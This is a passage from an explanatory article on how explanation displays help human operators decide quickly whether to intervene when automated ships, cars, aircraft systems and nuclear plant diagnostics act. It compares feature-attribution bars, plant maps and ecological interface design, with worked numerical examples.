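# Explanation interfaces for operators of safety-critical machines under time pressure

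## What an operator must judge, and how long there is to judge it

An explanation interface is a display, or part of one, that shows a person why an automated machine is acting as it is. Engineers who build such machines can study an explanation without time pressure. An operator, the person who supervises the machine and can intervene, has to read it while the machine is running, sometimes with only seconds left to intervene usefully. The problem arises in ships, cars, aircraft and control rooms, and designers disagree about how much an operator should see under these conditions.

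One such operator is an officer on the bridge of a vessel that is docking itself. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) describes a vessel of this kind in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. A neural network, trained by trial and error over about six million steps, steers the vessel to its berth from up to 400 metres away. The network receives nine numbers, including the distance to the berth, the heading error, the vessel's speeds, and the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. It sets five controls: the force and angle of each of two stern thrusters, and the force of one bow thruster.

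As a vessel approaches the quay, a good docking and a collision look the same to the officer for a while. Wind and current push a slow vessel around more than a fast one, so an odd burst from a thruster may be a sensible correction or the start of a mistake. The officer has to decide "within a short time span", as Gjærum and colleagues put it, whether to let the network continue or to take the controls, with the vessel, crew and equipment at risk.

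According to the manufacturer, Kongsberg, captains of the Bastø Fosen ferries between Horten and Moss in Norway, one of which carries 200 cars and 600 passengers, already start automatic docking with a button and can take manual control at any moment. Regulators still expect the crew to be able to do the job themselves. On the vessel described in the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Does not fear for his job after first automatic fjord crossing*, the officer in charge must dock by hand at least twice in every watch to maintain the skill.

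### Supervising a machine against the clock

In supervisory control, a computer runs the machine from moment to moment while a person monitors it, occasionally gives it instructions, and intervenes when necessary. In a handover, the automation detects a problem and passes control to the person. If the person has to notice the problem unprompted, the intervention is called a takeover. Takeovers are harder to time because the person may miss the first sign of trouble.

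The time window runs from the first sign that a decision is needed to the last moment when intervening still helps. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, call the end of this window the "last time to decide" and calculate it by subtracting the time the action needs to work from the deadline. In their example, a power line is overloaded, and the operator must act before it heats and expands so far that it disconnects automatically.

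The same subtraction applies at the quay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vessel will hit the quay in 40 seconds and the thrusters need 15 seconds to stop it, which leaves the officer 25 seconds to start them. Reading an explanation can take up only part of that time. If noticing the problem takes 5 seconds and reading the explanation takes 10, another 10 remain for looking out of the window, deciding what to do and reaching for the controls.

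By the end of those seconds, the officer needs situation awareness. *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time* (Zhou, Yang and de Winter, 2021) uses the standard definition by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The officer might see that the stern is swinging, understand that it is swinging too fast for the room left, and foresee that it will touch before the bow does.

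Reaching a judgment takes effort. Cognitive load, which studies of operators usually call workload, is the mental effort a task demands. Working memory holds only a handful of items at once, which limits how much load a person can bear. The officer at the quay must already attend to other displays, other sensors and their own eyes and ears, and Gjærum and colleagues give this as a reason to expect overload if an explanation adds much more.

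Researchers measure load in several ways, none of them clean:

- The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is a questionnaire. People rate six things, usually after the task: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they did. It is cheap and very common, but a rating given afterwards cannot pick out the five seconds in which somebody was swamped.
- A secondary task is an extra job, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Slow or missed presses suggest that the main task has left little capacity to spare. The extra job itself takes attention, so the method suits a simulator better than a real bridge.
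- Brain measures record electrical activity at the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) or the oxygen in the blood near the surface of the brain. They run continuously, though movement disturbs them.
- Eye measures include the width of the pupil, which grows with mental effort. It also grows in dim light, an awkward fact on a ship at night.

Load and situation awareness are separate quantities, and a bored operator can have little of either, but eye measures are used to estimate both. Zhou and colleagues used them to estimate awareness. Their 32 participants watched simulated driving clips of 1 to 20 seconds, then rebuilt each scene from memory, placing the other cars and judging their speeds. A model that used only eye measures, including pupil width, predicted the scores with a correlation of 0.72. A change in pupil width therefore does not by itself show whether a display has made people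 work harder or made them more aware, so a study needs a second measure to tell the two apart.

### What a feature attribution is

Many explanation interfaces rest on feature attributions. A feature is one input to a model, such as the vessel's speed, and its attribution is a number for how much that input contributed to one particular output. In the additive form, the contributions and a starting value add up to the output:

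output = baseline + sum of contributions

or, in symbols, f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₚ for a model with P inputs. The baseline φ₀ is the output in the absence of any information from the inputs. Zhou and colleagues use this sum in the form that belongs to SHAP, a widely used attribution method. In a linear model the arithmetic is simpler still: the baseline is the constant term, and each contribution is the input's value multiplied by its weight.

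In an invented case with three features, the output is the bow thruster's force towards the quay, in kilonewtons (kN), and the baseline is 4 kN.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the berth | 12 m | +1.5 kN per metre | +18 kN |
| Speed towards the quay | 0.3 m/s | −30 kN per m/s | −9 kN |
| Heading error | 6 degrees | −0.5 kN per degree | −3 kN |

The output is 4 + 18 − 9 − 3 = 10 kN. The vessel is still some way off, which adds 18 kN of push, and its speed and heading together subtract 12 kN.

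Such numbers are easy to misread. Gjærum and colleagues warn that a high importance for velocity means that velocity mattered a good deal to this action, not that the velocity was high. A more serious limit for someone deciding whether to intervene is that the attributions sum correctly whether or not the action is right. If the speed sensor were faulty and the vessel were really closing at 0.6 metres per second, the table would look exactly the same, and the thruster would still be pushing 10 kN towards the quay. Attributions show how much each input affected the output. The officer needs to know whether the vessel is about to hit something, and has to infer that unaided.

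### Transparency and explainability

Transparency means showing what the automation perceives, what it is doing and what it plans to do. Explainability means showing why it chose that. In the docking case, a chart of the detected quay, the berth and the planned path and an arrow for the 10 kN push both provide transparency. The split into +18, −9 and −3 provides explainability. An officer might well catch the faulty speed sensor by noticing on the chart that the real vessel is running ahead of the planned one, but might well learn nothing about the fault from the split.

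Writers in the field do not keep to this usage. Gjærum and colleagues call a model transparent when a person can follow its workings, which is unrelated to showing a plan on a chart. Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, found the terms inconsistent across 30 surveys and proposed three layers instead. The bottom layer is the explainability of the model, which is a job for algorithm researchers. The middle layer is explanations, which turn the model's results into text, pictures or speech. The top layer is the explainable interface, which fits those explanations to a particular user and task. In their account, transparency helps to form explanations but is only part of the process.

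The layers are useful because an interface can fail at any of them. For example, the officer may be unable to take in a faithful attribution, or may be shown a very readable screen that explains the model poorly. Both are concerns for autonomous ships. *Explainable AI for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* (Zhang and Xu, 2025), a review of 100 studies, lists opaque decision-making and badly calibrated interaction between people and automation as key barriers to safe adoption.

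### How long different operators have

How much explanation an operator can use depends on the time available, and the published figures for that time come from very different kinds of sources. For drivers, the source is a legal text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. For pilots, *TCAS pilot training issues*, from the international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA), gives the response times for TCAS, the system that warns of a mid-air collision and directs the pilot to climb or descend. For ships, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, asked 47 qualified ship's masters about occasions when a junior officer had called them to the bridge. Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous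 vessels*, had 32 people supervise simulated vessels remotely.

| Operator | Time | What the time covers | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver taking over | At least 10 s | From the car's demand to the earliest start of its own stopping manoeuvre; severe failures excepted | Requirement (United Nations) |
| Pilot answering a collision advisory | 5 s, then 2.5 s for any later advisory | From the advisory to the start of the response | Requirement on the pilot, and a design assumption (IFALPA) |
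| Ship's master called to the bridge | 8 to 10 min, of which about 3 min go on getting there and grasping the situation | From the call to the last useful moment | Averages recalled from memory (Wróbel and colleagues) |
| Remote supervisor of vessels | 20 s or 60 s | The critical window in a simulator | Set by the experimenters (Veitch and colleagues) |
| Rail control-room operator | "Within minutes" | Decisions after an accident or technical failure | General description (Mussi and colleagues) |

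None of these times was measured. The driver's ten seconds, in particular, is how long the car must wait for a response before it starts bringing itself to a standstill, not how long drivers need. The car keeps driving itself during that time, covering about 360 metres at 130 km/h, and must step up its warning within four seconds. A separate clause requires enough time for a safe transition but doesn't specify a number. Ten seconds may be tight, since Wróbel and colleagues cite earlier work that puts a safe takeover at around 20 seconds or more, even for somebody already at the controls.

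The rules for cars are also changing. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulation for fully automated driving. Its adoption is not yet final. The United Nations received the draft on 28 July, and according to its notice (United Nations, 2026), the regulation fails if more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months.

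For pilots, the figure is also a design assumption, because the collision-avoidance logic calculates its advisories as if the pilot will respond after a standard delay. *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, from Europe's air traffic research programme, SESAR, notes that pilots do not very often respond exactly as the system expects, and that this reduces its safety benefit. The proposed remedy is to let the autopilot respond, so that the response no longer depends on a pilot reading the advisory in time.

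On average, the masters said they needed three minutes and had eight or more. But some said they needed as much as ten minutes in an emergency, which is longer than the average window of 8.1 minutes in the situations they remembered as most stressful. Experience made no difference to the times they gave. All the times are from memory and include the walk to the bridge, which an officer already there or in a remote control centre does not have to make.

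The masters' opinions of the information they got on arrival are more useful for designing displays. Of 37 who described their most stressful call, 27 rated the handover by the officer on watch as effective, and only 18 said the same of the bridge's alarms and messages. An explanation interface on an automated ship would have to replace that officer's handover.

Veitch and colleagues found that people performed worse when they had less time, and also when they had three vessels to watch instead of one. The figures for available time are rough, but they show that operators in the cockpit and the car have seconds, while those on a merchant ship's bridge or in a rail control room usually have minutes. A ship's master with eight minutes could easily spend ten seconds reading, but that is twice as long as a pilot has. The officer at the quay is probably closer to the pilot, because the time available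 depends on speed and distance, and both are small.

Designers have proposed three things to show an operator in that time. Gjærum and colleagues would show a few attributions, drawn on a picture of the machine. Others would show the surroundings and the machine's plan, and let the operator judge whether the plan is sound. Aircraft collision-avoidance systems give the pilot an instruction immediately and leave the explanation for later.

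## First view: show a few attributions, drawn on a picture of the machine

Each of the docking network's eight inputs contributes to five thruster commands, so a full set of attributions at any moment is 40 numbers. An officer with ten seconds to read them would have a quarter of a second for each. Gjærum and colleagues propose reducing the 40 numbers to four bars, shown with a picture of the vessel marked with the thrusters' forces and angles. Engineers in South Korea have designed a similar display for nuclear control rooms, where there are hundreds of readings.

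The best argument for both designs is that operators already know most of what they need. An experienced officer can judge from distance, speed and heading what a ship ought to be doing, but can't tell from the bridge which of those the network is responding to. Four bars would show this and take little time to read, and anyone who wants all 40 numbers can look them up after the vessel has docked.

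The picture should also save time. To use a number from a list, the officer must first work out which part of the ship it belongs to and which way it points. An arrow at the stern shows both. Engineers use the term "mimic display" for a schematic that places information at the part it concerns, and control-room crews already work with large ones. Only trials comparing pictures with lists can show how much time this saves.

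Suppose the water around the vessel is clear, but the obstacle bar is by far the longest of the four. The officer can see through the window that there is nothing to avoid, and so has a reason to put a hand on the controls. The thruster commands alone would not give that warning, since an evasive burst and a correction for wind can look the same. Attributions are most useful for catching this sort of error, in which the network responds to the wrong input. They did not help the officer with the faulty speed sensor, because the network was responding to the right input but had the wrong value for it.

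### A tree that runs beside the network

The docking network has nine inputs. Three locate the berth by its distance ahead of the vessel, its distance to the side, and the heading error. Three are the vessel's forward, sideways and turning velocities, and two give the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle. The ninth records whether the vessel has hit something. It matters only in training, where a collision brought a large penalty and ended the run.

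On the output side, each stern thruster can push with up to 100 kN, pull with up to 70 kN, and swivel 90 degrees either way. The bow thruster can push sideways with up to 50 kN in either direction. The network has two layers of 400 artificial neurons each between its inputs and outputs. Its roughly 165,000 connections are far too many for anyone to work out the reason for an output by inspecting them.

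Gjærum and colleagues therefore train a linear model tree as a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network. Each branching point in the tree is a yes-or-no test of a single input, such as whether the berth is more than 20 metres ahead (an invented threshold). The results lead to one of the tree's end points, or leaves. Each leaf covers one region of possible situations and holds five linear formulas, one for each thruster command. Together, the formulas in all the leaves approximate the network's curved behaviour.

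They ran the network from 1,000 starting points in the simulated harbour and recorded what it did. They used the runs from 800 of those points to build the tree, 50 to choose between versions and 150 to test the result. At each branching point, the building program tries many questions and keeps the one that brings the tree's commands closest to the network's, measured by squared error. It never revisits a choice, which makes it quick, but it misses good questions that could only follow a poor one.

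Their main improvement was to put the questions in a fixed order. The program tries position and heading first, then the obstacle, then the velocities, which is closer to the way guidance systems work. An earlier tree, from *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2021), had no such order. It needed ten rounds of data collection and ended with 681 leaves. The new tree has 312, none more than 12 levels down, and its commands differ from the network's by about 1 to 2% of each control's range on average. That is still too many leaves for a person to follow the whole tree, so the display uses only the leaf that applies at that moment.

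Gjærum and colleagues see two main benefits in a tree, which are that it is fast enough to run live and that a person can inspect its parts. Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas (2021), in *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking*, compared it on the same task with two popular alternatives, Kernel SHAP and LIME. LIME fits a new simple model around every situation it explains, and methods that do this are often too slow for live use. A tree is fitted before the vessel leaves port. The live work is then a dozen comparisons and five short sums, which run in parallel while the network steers.

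### From 40 numbers to four bars

The collision flag plays no part in the tree, so each linear formula at a leaf contains eight products of a weight and a value. Gjærum and colleagues turn these into attributions by dividing each one by the total size of all eight:

share of a feature = (its weight × its value) ÷ (sum of the absolute values of all eight products)

or, in symbols, I_F = w_F x_F / Σ|w_f x_f|.

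In the earlier example, the three features contributed +18, −9 and −3 kN. The absolute values add up to 30 kN, so the shares are +0.60, −0.30 and −0.10. These shares have no units, and they omit the 4 kN baseline because the formula leaves out the constant. They show only the relative weight of each feature in one command, with a sign for its direction.

For each feature, the program then adds up the absolute values of its shares in the five commands. Next, it adds together the totals for related features. The distances ahead and to the side become "distance", the three velocities become "velocity", and the obstacle's distance and direction become "obstacle". Heading stays on its own.

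Here is one instant of a docking worked through. All the numbers are invented.

| Feature | Stern thruster 1, force | Stern thruster 1, angle | Stern thruster 2, force | Stern thruster 2, angle | Bow thruster, force | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ahead | +0.30 | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.10 | +0.05 | 0.80 |
| Distance to the side | +0.10 | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.25 | +0.40 | 1.15 |
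| Heading error | −0.05 | +0.15 | +0.10 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| Forward speed | −0.30 | −0.05 | −0.30 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.75 |
| Sideways speed | −0.05 | −0.15 | +0.05 | −0.15 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Turning speed | +0.05 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| Distance to the obstacle | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.35 |
| Direction of the obstacle | −0.05 | +0.10 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.35 |

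Without their signs, the shares in each control's column add up to 1, so the last column adds up to 5. Grouping its eight sums gives the four bars:

| Bar | Calculation | Length | Part of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.80 + 1.15 | 1.95 | 39% |
| Velocity | 0.75 + 0.60 + 0.40 | 1.75 | 35% |
| Obstacle | 0.35 + 0.35 | 0.70 | 14% |
| Heading | 0.60 | 0.60 | 12% |

The officer sees two long bars and two short ones. At this moment, the position of the berth and the vessel's own movement together account for about three quarters of the attribution, and the nearest obstacle for a seventh. This split is plausible for a vessel approaching a clear berth. If the obstacle bar suddenly grew to half the total, the officer would want to know why.

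The arithmetic can mislead anybody who reads the bars that way. A feature with a value of zero always gets a share of zero, so a vessel exactly in line with its berth has no heading bar, even if the network would react sharply to a deviation of one degree. In open water, the distance to the nearest obstacle is large, which can lengthen the obstacle bar even when the weight is small. Close to the quay, the distance shrinks and the bar gets shorter, unless the weight at the new leaf is larger. A long obstacle bar in clear water therefore gave the officer good reason to look again, but it didn't prove that there was an error.

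The bars can also change abruptly when the situation has hardly changed, because a different set of formulas takes over when the vessel crosses from one region of the tree to the next. Where a leaf holds only constants, there are no attributions to show. The formula also leaves out the questions that led to the leaf, although Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge that these matter. If the tree reached a cautious leaf because the quay was less than 15 metres away, the bars would not show that reason.

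### Why the commands go on the vessel

The other half of the display shows what the network is doing. Listing the five commands can mislead, because a thruster's force and angle only make sense together. If the force is zero, for instance, the angle has no effect.

Different lists can also have the same result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both stern thrusters push straight ahead with 20 kN, giving the vessel 40 kN of forward push. Now suppose each pushes with 40 kN, one turned 60 degrees to port and the other 60 degrees to starboard. The sideways parts cancel, and the forward part of each is 40 × cos 60° = 20 kN, so the total is again 40 kN forward. If the thrusters are placed symmetrically, neither setting turns the ship. An officer watching the list would see every stern number change and might well suspect a fault, even though the vessel's motion stayed the same.

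Gjærum and colleagues address this by drawing each thruster's force and angle on the vessel, along with the total force and turning effect. The total forward force is the sum of each thruster's force times the cosine of its angle, and the total sideways force uses the sine. The turning effect also depends on where each thruster sits on the hull. In the invented case, the arrows at the stern would swing outwards and the arrow for the total force would stay where it was. The same drawing also shows the vessel's speeds and position, and a second picture shows the vessel in the harbour.

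The display draws the commands on the ship and shows the attributions in separate bars that accompany them, because a thruster has a natural place on the hull and velocity does not. The total arrow, which is a form of transparency rather than an attribution, may well be the most useful item on the screen, since the officer can compare it directly with the gap between the ship and the quay.

### Two readers with different jobs

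Gjærum and colleagues designed a second display for the network's developers. It plots the attributions, inputs and commands over a whole docking, with shading to mark where the tree and the network disagree. A training run could last 2,500 steps with 40 attributions each, or 100,000 attributions in total. The researchers accept that nobody could use this display in real time.

The two displays rest on a comparison of the two readers:

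| | Developer | Officer or other operator |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Good at analysis, may know little about ships | Knows ships, may not be good at analysis |
| Setting | A simulator, with nothing to damage | A real vessel, with people and equipment at risk |
| Time | No pressure | Real time, under pressure |
| Tools | Mathematical and analytical software | None |
| Amount of detail | As much as possible, from a single source | Only what is necessary, on top of many other sources |
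| Unusual situations | Seeks them out, to find faults | Wants to avoid them |
| On seeing odd behaviour | Lets it continue and studies it | Intervenes |

The last row matters most for design. A developer who misreads a plot can go back to it, so a display that rewards long study does no harm. The officer reads in order to act, so a detail that doesn't bear on whether to intervene wastes time. In *Human-Centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Marine Autonomous Surface Vehicles*, Veitch and Alsos (2021) argue more broadly that work on explaining autonomous vessels began with what developers need and now has to consider the people who will use the vessels.

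Gjærum and Ole Andreas Alsos, a design researcher, based the comparison on their own reasoning about the two jobs, without interviewing or observing seafarers. Most of it is hard to dispute, and it supports showing fewer numbers in a format that is quicker to read. But it doesn't show that officers should get attributions. A designer who followed its standard of showing only what is necessary might drop the bars and keep the ship, the quay and the arrows.

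### A map of a nuclear plant

The Korean design comes from *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2025), a study at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology that used a simulator of a pressurised water reactor. A neural network identifies the abnormal event that seems to be under way, such as a leaking tube, and the operators then pick the procedure for that event. This saves them from comparing the alarms and symptoms with hundreds of possible events, but they have to decide whether to believe the diagnosis, so they need an explanation of it. The network doesn't run the plant, so there are no control actions to explain.

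Shin and colleagues first assigned 391 readings to 30 systems or components of the plant, from three readings for residual heat removal to 48 for the drains and vents of the feedwater heaters. They then arranged the readings as an image of 38 by 50 pixels, in which each system occupies a block that matches its place on a map of the plant. Some readings appear more than once to fill their block. One layer of the image holds the current values, and another holds the change over the last five seconds.

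The arrangement suits a convolutional neural network, which was developed for pictures and examines small neighbouring patches of an image. An abnormal event often begins in one part of a plant and leaves the rest undisturbed, so it appears as a local blotch on this image. Shin and colleagues trained the network on 425 simulated scenarios, covering normal operation and 15 abnormal events, and it reached 99.98% accuracy on 315 new ones. A comparison network given the same readings in random order did just as well, so the map layout did not make the diagnosis more accurate. The layout made the explanation concentrate more on a few readings.

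To find out which readings led to a diagnosis, they use layer-wise relevance propagation. The method begins with the network's score for the event it has named and passes that score back through the layers. Each neuron's relevance goes to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to how much each contributed:

relevance passed to neuron j = (positive contribution of j ÷ sum of all positive contributions) × relevance of the receiving neuron

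The full formula adds these amounts up over all the receiving neurons and includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. For example, a neuron with a relevance of 0.8 might receive contributions of +3, +1 and −2 from the layer below. The formula ignores the −2 and assigns 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6 and 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2 to the neurons that contributed +3 and +1. Repeating this down to the first layer gives every reading on the image a score, which the program rescales to lie between 0 and 1. Shin and colleagues left out the negative contributions to avoid giving operators conflicting information.

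In a heat map of these scores for a leak in the component cooling water, most of the red was around the cooling water system, but there were also patches in parts of the plant with no clear connection to it. The scores reflect whatever helped the network tell 16 situations apart in its training data, which may not make sense to an engineer.

### Filtering the map with a model of flows

A separate model of the plant, built by hand with a technique called multilevel flow modelling, filters out these stray spots. It describes how water, steam and energy pass between the 30 systems, in three networks of mass flow and three of energy flow. For each event, Shin and colleagues set one or two elements of this model to an abnormal state. For a leak in the line that drains water from the reactor coolant, for example, they set the flow through that line to low. The model then traces the consequences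 as a tree in which each branch is one possible path through the plant.

The program scores each system by the highest relevance among its readings, adds up the scores along each branch and displays only the branch with the largest total. In an invented example, one branch contains the steam generator (0.9), a feedwater heater (0.6) and the pressuriser (0.4), for a total of 1.9, while another contains the steam generator (0.9) and the turbine (0.3), for 1.2. The program displays the first branch. If a water system scores 0.8 but lies on neither branch, the operators won't see it, however much it influenced the network. Adding up the scores also favours long branches over short ones.

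The interface marks the relevant systems in red on an overview map of the plant, with larger markers for more relevant systems. In practice, the map would need to match the layout that operators know from the large panel in their control room. Operators can press the name of a marked system to see live graphs of its most relevant readings. The main screen doesn't show the relevance scores or the network's confidence in its diagnosis.

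Shin and colleagues examined three events in detail. The table compares the systems named in the usual conditions for starting the procedure with those that scored highest before the filter and those that appeared on the map.

| Event | Usual conditions for the procedure | Highest relevance before the filter | Shown on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking steam generator tube | Pressuriser, reactor coolant system, volume control tank, charging system | Essential service water, steam generator, low-pressure feedwater heater | Steam generator, low-pressure feedwater heater, pressuriser |
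| Loss of seal water to a reactor coolant pump | The pump itself | Moisture and reheat steam, the pump, the reactor | Volume control tank, the pump, the reactor |
| Loss of condenser vacuum | Exhaust hood of the low-pressure turbine, condensate system | Essential service water, low-pressure feedwater heater, condensate system | Circulating water, low-pressure feedwater heater, condensate system |

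In each case the filter removed one system that was hard to connect with the event, and another took its place. The map agrees fairly well with the procedure for the pump, but for the leaking tube the two share only the pressuriser. Shin and colleagues consider this a strength, because the feedwater heater's temperature changes in such a leak and could give operators a clue that the procedure omits.

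The map could also send operators to the wrong place. The display calls the marked systems the "cause" of the diagnosis in the sense that their readings led the network to it, but they may not be the cause of the trouble in the plant. When a steam generator tube leaks, nothing is wrong with the feedwater heater. An operator in a hurry who takes a red marker on the heater to mean that it is broken would waste time there. Marking pieces of equipment makes the map quick to read, and it also makes the map persuasive.

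### What the designers tested

Neither group reported showing its display to operators. Gjærum and colleagues ended their October 2021 paper by recommending that the intended users evaluate how efficiently the displays convey information and how they affect trust. The abstract of Gjærum's doctoral thesis, *Machine learning in robotics* (2023), still describes the two displays as suggestions. Shin and colleagues also left a usability evaluation to future work, and pointed out that operators would have to take in the new information in addition to what their existing tasks require.

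The nuclear group tested, without human participants, whether the relevance scores pick out readings the network uses. They replaced the ten most relevant readings with normal values, one after another, and measured how far the network's performance fell. On their scale, about 10 means the replacements made no difference, and lower is better. The chosen method scored 9.38 with the readings in the map layout and 9.69 with them in random order. Two other explanation methods scored 9.60 and 9.96 on the map layout. The chosen method did best, but only by a small margin, and the network evidently did not need most of the readings rated most relevant. The test did not measure whether an operator would understand the map.

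Later work on docking added detail to the explanations instead of shortening them. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) uses the same tree of 312 leaves to produce contrastive explanations, which explain why the network chose one action instead of another. Each explanation states how the command would have differed if the situation had differed in a certain way. The program starts at the leaf in use and works outwards through its neighbours. In each, it searches for a situation that is close to the present one but leads to a clearly different command, favouring situations that change only a few inputs. It then feeds that situation to the network and reports the network's command, so the statement holds for the network as well as for the tree.

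A search of this kind took 0.036 seconds on average over 250 docking situations. Gjærum and colleagues remark that this is faster than a person can interpret the answer, so any further gain in speed has to come from the presentation. Their presentation here was a step back from the four bars. A sentence became unwieldy with so many inputs and commands, so they used a table, but they added that a suitable picture would be quicker.

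They also ran into situations that can't exist. Changing one input while holding another fixed may break the laws of physics, as when a vessel moves nearer to its berth but no nearer to the quay beside it. For a simple pendulum, they solved this by choosing independent inputs, but they expected docking to be much harder. An officer shown an impossible comparison in the last seconds before reaching the quay would waste time on it. They again left for later the question of whether even the possible comparisons help people understand the system.

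Alsos has since co-written a paper on a head-up display for ships' bridges and remote operation centres, according to NTNU's publication list *ROC & human factors*. Such a display lays information over the view ahead, about as close as possible to where the operator already looks.

The nuclear group has gone in two directions, one of which is to check the attributions automatically. Shin, Bae and Lee (2025), in *An approach to validating abnormal event diagnoses with Explainable AI*, trained a second model on the patterns of relevance that normally accompany each event. The second model marks a diagnosis as untrustworthy when the pattern doesn't fit it, and in simulations it caught about 80% of the wrong diagnoses. An operator with little time can read a warning not to trust a diagnosis far more quickly than a map. But about one wrong diagnosis in five still gets no warning, and operators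 would also need to know how often the second model flags correct ones.

The other approach keeps the plant diagram but surrounds it with different information. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, July 2026) presents a screen with a diagram that shows systems in red, orange or yellow for a high, medium or low contribution. Selecting a system brings up its main readings. Other panels show the most likely diagnosis, how long the plant has before an automatic shutdown, whether the conditions for starting the procedure are met, and whether a sensor is faulty.

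Cho and Lee chose these contents to address errors that operators might make at each stage of handling an abnormal event. They include the diagnosis and its reasons because a crew might confuse one cause with another, and the countdown because a crew might misjudge the time available. Alarms, the state of the plant, the top diagnosis and the check against the procedure should always be available, while the details of the contributions should appear only on request. Cho and Lee have not yet connected the screen to a plant simulator to measure its effect on operators' situation awareness, response times and diagnoses.

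## Second view: show the surroundings and the machine's plan

Suppose a chart on the bridge shows a self-docking vessel's planned path running through a moored boat. The officer can see that the plan is wrong, and would take the controls whether the network was responding mainly to distance or to velocity. Supporters of the second view think operators should judge automation this way, by comparing its plan with the physical situation, without having to read what drove the model. They would display the surroundings as the machine has detected them, its planned actions, and how close it is to the limits of safe operation.

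To check the machine's plan against the surroundings, an operator needs a source of information other than the machine's sensors. On a ship's bridge, the operator can look out of the window. In a remote control centre, the picture of the surroundings and the plan may both depend on the same sensors, so a boat that the sensors miss will appear in neither.

The most developed method for building such displays is ecological interface design, which the engineers Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen worked out around 1990. They took the name from ecological psychology, which studies how people perceive and act in their natural surroundings. They focused mainly on industrial plants, where the operator can't see the process directly and has to rely on the display.

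*Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) starts from a review of 29 serious cases from the nuclear industry and 100 air accidents, carried out by a research programme at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. The errors that caused accidents arose when operators met situations that were new to them and that designers had not anticipated. Under normal conditions, experienced operators could often make up for a poor display. A designer who lists the likely faults and provides the information for each one will therefore miss the cases that matter most.

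### Tying a shoe with fifteen dials

Conventional control rooms had one indicator for each sensor. In *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) illustrate the problem with this. They imagine somebody tying a shoe by typing commands to a pair of robotic arms. The person can't see the shoe, only fifteen dials that give three coordinates each for the two laces, the two arms and the shoe. The dials locate everything, but the task is absurdly hard, and a broken lace would be very difficult to notice.

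The task is difficult because operators have to combine the readings in their heads. Somebody with a ruler can work out the area of a triangle only by knowing the formula and doing the calculation. Vicente and Rasmussen want the display to combine the readings and show the operator the quantity that matters. Replacing dials with a computer screen doesn't help if the screen shows the same separate readings.

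To decide which quantities to display, Vicente and Rasmussen treat a working machine as a set of relationships that must hold. If, for example, 10 litres of water flow into a tank each minute and 6 flow out, the volume must rise by 4 litres a minute. If it rises by only 1, then 3 litres a minute are leaking away or a sensor is wrong, even though each reading looks normal by itself. The operator can detect this only if the display includes inflow, outflow and volume. Since nobody knows in advance which relationship will break, Vicente and Rasmussen argue for showing every relationship relevant to the machine's goals.

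The same reasoning would have helped the officer with the faulty speed sensor. The sensor reported 0.3 metres per second, so the distance to the berth should have fallen from 12 metres to 9 in ten seconds. The vessel was actually moving at 0.6 metres per second, so the distance fell to 6 metres. A display that showed the reported speed beside the rate at which the distance was shrinking would have exposed the fault, as long as the distance came from a different sensor.

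### Five descriptions of the same machine

Designers find these relationships with an abstraction hierarchy, which describes a machine at several levels. Each level provides the means of achieving the one above it. Vicente and Rasmussen use five levels for industrial processes. The examples in the last two columns are illustrative.

| Level | What it describes | Tank of heated water | Docking vessel |
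|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the machine is for | Supplying enough water at the right temperature | Reaching the berth without damage |
| Abstract function | Flows and balances of mass, energy, information or value | Water and heat entering, leaving and stored | Momentum to lose in the distance that remains |
| Generalised function | The basic functions that keep those flows in order | Pumping, heating, storing | Propelling, turning, braking |
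| Physical function | Components, their capacities and their connections | Pumps, valves and heaters, with their settings | Thrusters, with their forces and limits |
| Physical form | Appearance and location | Where each pump and pipe is | Where each thruster is on the hull |

An operator can start at the top and follow only the branch that leads to the problem. Vicente and Rasmussen give the example of a television repairer who, once they know the power supply has failed, can ignore every component unrelated to it. At the quay, an officer might see that the vessel has too much momentum for the distance left, look at the braking force, and find that one thruster is producing none.

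The upper levels are probably the most useful to someone with only seconds to act. The vessel's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its deceleration. At 0.6 metres per second, with an invented deceleration of 0.02 metres per second squared, it is 0.36 ÷ 0.04 = 9 metres. A line of that length drawn ahead of the bow would show the officer, without any arithmetic, whether the vessel can still stop in time. If the line reached past the quay, the officer would have reason to act immediately.

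### Skill, rule and knowledge

The hierarchy determines what to show. For how to show it, Vicente and Rasmussen rely on Rasmussen's distinction between three levels of behaviour:

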